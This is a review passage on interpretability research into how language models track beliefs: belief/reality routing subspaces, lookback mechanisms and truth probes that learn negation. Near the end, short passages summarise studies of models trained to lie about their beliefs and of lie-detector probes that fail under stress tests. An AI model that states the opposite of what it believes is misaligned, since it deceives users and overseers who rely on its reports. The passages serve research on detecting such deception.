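A model with a bias like this can still have a sound procedure for keeping beliefs and facts separate. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for such a procedure in models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. A typical text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red," after which the model completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

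Both colours appear in the text, so a model can't succeed by repeating the only colour it has read. The order of the two sentences varies at random, so always naming the last colour gives the right answer only half the time. These precautions are necessary because, on a harder task about what one character thinks another believes, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two. Models without instruction training also tended to name the last colour in the cup texts, so Steele and colleagues first showed them a few worked examples. These used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test, so the models couldn't copy a rule tied to particular clauses.

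In the simplest intervention, the model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue" and would normally answer "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. Steele and colleagues run it on a second text in which the colour is red. They copy one small part of the internal state from the red run into the blue run as the model is about to answer, and the answer changes to "red". To find the right part, a search procedure looks for a subspace, a small set of directions among the thousands in which activations can vary. If h is the state in the blue run and d the state in the red run, the new state is

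h′ = h + P(d − h),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. Everything else about the blue run stays the same.

They then tested whether this subspace marks the colour as something Anna believes. If it did, a subspace found with questions about Anna should have little effect on questions about the real cup. Instead, it had 95% as much effect on those questions in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo 2 7B. A random subspace had almost no effect. Steele and colleagues call the subspace a value slot because it holds a colour without recording whether the colour is believed or real.

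This result alone is weak evidence about belief, because a part of the state that held only the colour the model was about to name would also change both kinds of answer. The effect appeared at five layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, so it isn't confined to the final layers. But whatever distinguishes Anna's belief from the facts must be somewhere else.

Steele and colleagues found that part of the model's state at the last token of the question selects whose version of events the model reports. In their example, Anna's cup is red but she believes it is blue, and the model normally answers the question "The cup is" with "red". They copied part of the state from an unrelated text, which stated a belief about another object in a third colour, such as green, into the run about Anna's cup. The answer should become "green" if the copied part carried a colour,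 or "blue" if it selected whose version of events to report. The answer changed to the believed colour every time. Copying a similar part of the state from a text about reality changed answers about Anna's belief to the real colour, also every time.

Steele and colleagues call these parts routers. The routers for belief and reality are largely separate, since using one in place of the other recovered no more than 28% of the effect in any model. They had set a limit of 30% before testing Mistral and OLMo 2. They also removed each router from ordinary runs without replacing it. In OLMo 2, correct answers about belief fell from 95.6% to 0% and those about reality from 100% to 2.2%, while removing a random subspace made almost no difference. This makes it unlikely that the copying interventions worked by forcing a change through a part of the state that the model doesn't normally use.

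A model could still use a shortcut on these texts. "Believes" always marks one colour and "in reality" the other, so the model could match "Anna thinks" with the "believes" clause and "In fact" with the "in reality" clause. The experiments found somewhere to store a colour and a way to switch between clauses, but the shortcut would need both of these too. In one Qwen model, a router found with "believes" also worked with "reckons" and "is convinced", so it doesn't depend on a single word. But all three expressions normally introduce something the person accepts. A stricter test would use texts such as "Anna believed the cup was blue until she looked inside the cupboard and saw it was red", where the clause with the belief verb no longer gives her current belief.

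Some of the texts don't state the character's belief, so the model has to infer it. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think it is blue. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol sees, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief, adding a sentence about who saw whom left the answer unchanged in all the Qwen runs and 95% of the Mistral ones. In models without instruction training, a subspace found with stated beliefs kept at least 74% of its effect on inferred ones, and vice versa. Both kinds of belief therefore seem to use much the same subspace, even though only the inferred kind depends on what the character saw.

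These results come from three sentence templates and a small set of colours, and each internal test used between 72 and 96 new items. Replacing colours with materials gave a similar result for the slot in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model met the accuracy requirements for the cup texts on only one of five samples of items, whereas the larger one met them on all five. Steele and colleagues describe the experiments as controlled tests of a mechanism and acknowledge the small set of templates as a limitation.

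### Finding what a character knows

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model works out a character's unstated belief, mainly in Llama 3 70B. The stories involve two people in a restaurant. Bob fills one opaque container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. If asked what Carla believes her own container holds, the model should answer "coffee". If asked what she believes Bob's container holds, it should answer "unknown", unless the story says that Carla can observe Bob.

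According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels people, containers and drinks by their order in the story, so Carla is the second person and coffee the second drink. Next to each drink, it stores the labels of the person and container that go with it. When the model is given a question about Carla, it creates another copy of her label at the end of the text. Attention matches the two copies and retrieves what is stored beside the earlier one, which is only the label "second drink". They call this a lookback. Another lookback uses that label to find the word "coffee".

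They tested this by copying the state at the last token from a second story into the original. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills her container with tea. Copying the state after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the state already held the answer. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", which isn't the right answer to either story. The lookback account predicts this because the state at that stage holds only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. A simple link between Carla and the word "coffee" would not explain the answer "beer".

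Prakash and colleagues found similar evidence for how the model uses a sentence such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions". They copied states from a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which she couldn't, and checked whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Copying the state at the sentence about observing worked in layers 10 to 23. Copying the state at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither change was enough alone, but both together were. One would expect this if the model has to match a label at the sentence with a copy of it at the question.

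The experiments cover only stories that the model answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds but don't explain its failures. The stories also state who can observe whom, which makes it easier to infer what characters know from what they can see. Models failed at this inference when Ullman put the cat in a transparent box.

The lookback is also less specific to belief than the questions suggest. A model would need the same kind of search to say what Carla put in her own container, which wouldn't count as reasoning about belief. The sentences about observing are better evidence of such reasoning, because the model has to determine which facts are available to Carla. Steele and colleagues think a lookback fills their value slot when a belief has to be inferred, while a stated belief goes in directly. They also suspect their router is related to the label created by the question, but they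 haven't tested this.

### Reducing attention to the claim

These experiments concern characters in stories. With KaBLE's questions about the user's own beliefs, the suspected problem is task confusion, in which a model checks whether the claim is true instead of reporting the belief. Nguyen and Salim looked for signs of this in their ten models by measuring how much of the attention at the last token before the answer went to the claim. When the claim was false, this share was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones in every model. The difference was statistically significant in nine, even after they controlled for the claim's length.

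More attention to the claim might cause the wrong answers or merely accompany them. To find out, Nguyen and Salim reduced it while the models were writing their answers. A model computes a score s for each earlier token and gives that token attention in proportion to eˢ. They changed the scores for the claim's tokens to

s′ = s + α,

where α is negative. With α = −2, the value they used for Llama 3.1 8B, each of these tokens gets about 14% of its former weight relative to the other tokens. They chose the strength for each model on 50 questions of each type and measured the effect on 450 others.

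Llama 3.1 8B then confirmed 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%. A general tendency to say "yes" could produce such a gain, so Nguyen and Salim also asked "Is it true that p?" after the same statements. Accuracy on false claims fell from 83% to 80%. The change corrected about 29% of the wrong answers about belief but spoiled only about 4% of the right answers about truth. A small increase in yes-saying may explain part of the gain, but not most of it.

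The intervention doesn't change the activations of other tokens in the prompt, which already contain information about the claim. This may be why Llama could still judge whether the claim was true.

Of the other nine models, eight changed by no more than about one percentage point on the belief questions, averaged over true and false claims, and Llama 3.2 3B got 2.4 points worse. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B had the largest difference in attention, with the claim getting 86% more on wrong answers than on right ones, but its accuracy only went from 64.7% to 64.4%. Telling the same model not to check facts had greatly improved its answers about false beliefs. In that model, attention to the claim while answering may be a sign of the confusion rather than its main cause, or the confusion may already be present before the answer begins.

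### Probes that learned the word "not"

Distinguishing a sign from a cause is especially hard with probes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined two methods others had proposed for reading a model's beliefs from its activations. For one method, they trained probes on true and false sentences about animals, cities, companies and other subjects, using activations from a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. Each probe usually did well on a subject left out of its training.

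The training sentences contained few negations. In results from three layers, accuracy fell sharply on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

| Test sentences | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 |
| Negated scientific facts | 37–41 |
| Negated facts, after more training | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 |
| Negated sentences about companies | 43–56 |
| Negated sentences about companies, after more training | 57–63 |

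Even extra training on the positive versions of the test sentences and on negated sentences about the other subject didn't help much. About half of the negated sentences were true, so most of the first probes did worse than guessing. A probe that classified 82% of the positive facts correctly but ignored "not" completely would have done worse still, getting only about 18% of the negated ones right. The probes evidently responded to negation, but not in the way they would need to in order to track truth.

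The other method, which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, doesn't need anyone to label sentences as true or false. It uses pairs such as "The earth is flat" (x⁺) and "The earth is not flat" (x⁻), and trains a probe p to make this quantity small:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a sentence and its negation. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every sentence. A probe can make both parts small by detecting which sentence is true, but also by detecting which one contains "not".

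Levinstein and Herrmann's probes often detected negation rather than truth. In the last layer, they gave positive sentences an average probability of 0.97 of being true and negated sentences 0.04, although only about half of each kind were true. Accuracy was 55%. Levinstein and Herrmann had applied the method's usual adjustment to the activations, which is meant to hide which sentences are negated, but it did not solve the problem. The probe had learned a lexical heuristic, but this does not establish whether the language model itself used one.

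Training on more sentences with "not" would probably produce better probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe could still detect something other than truth. Researchers can label only sentences whose truth is settled, and such sentences are usually also widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected either of these properties instead would also score well. Requiring the probabilities for a sentence and its negation to add up to 1 doesn't solve this, because the probability that a sentence is both true and widely believed, for instance, and the probability that it isn't both also add up to 1.

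In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and many failed. They also built data in which truth conflicted with a property that usually accompanies it, such as how likely a response was or whether it complied with an instruction. Many of the probes tracked that property instead of truth.

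Testing a lie detector properly requires models that say the opposite of what they believe. Cooney and Africa (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that models trained to do this often don't. They made 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were just told to lie. A detector that used the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, though partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

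The wording of a prompt can also affect readings that need no trained probe. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache, 2026) translated the activations of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 into words the model was disposed to produce. It measured how much probability went to words of support such as "true", words of refutation such as "false", and hedges such as "maybe". Hedges were prominent when a user stated a false belief, but they were just as prominent for true beliefs in the same sentence pattern, because the phrase "the answer to whether … is" makes words like "depends" likely. The hedging was therefore not evidence that false beliefs left the model unsure how to respond. Two other findings also turned out to be largely effects of the prompts or of where in the text the researchers took the reading.

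The balance between refutation and support still leaned more towards refutation after false beliefs than after true ones in the same pattern under these controls. It also differed greatly depending on whether a second source denied or confirmed a claim, but that difference could be a reaction to words of denial. The study used 20 items per condition, one model and no interventions, so it is most useful as a warning about comparing prompts that differ in grammar.

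### When an internal state counts as a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for deciding whether to call a model's internal state a belief. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the state is mostly right about subjects on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is consistent across negation, combinations of sentences and rewordings that keep the meaning.
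- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to decide what to output.

A probe's accuracy isn't enough by itself, because a probe can extract accurate answers from a model that never uses them. Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper gives an analogy. If a man's uncle is always wrong about share prices, the man can make good forecasts by reversing his uncle's predictions. The forecasts contain information from the uncle, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares.

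Interventions can test whether a model uses an internal state to produce its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine changing a model's internal state so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, then asking it what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the state was probably guiding its advice. Such tests are harder when the model's goal is unknown, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but give different outputs.

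These criteria concern what the model itself treats as true, whereas the slot and router concern its answers about what Anna believes. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found are beliefs. A model, like a filing system, could accurately record Anna's opinion about the cup without having one of its own.

Even so, coherence and uniformity are useful standards for a state that records someone else's belief, because epistemic competence also requires correct answers when the wording changes. Steele and colleagues have good evidence that their models use the routers. Their evidence for coherence is one model's results with "reckons" and "is convinced", and their evidence for uniformity is a change from colours to materials in the slot experiment. Nobody has yet shown that the same router gives the right answer after "Anna doubts that the cup is blue" or "Anna has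 stopped believing that the cup is blue".
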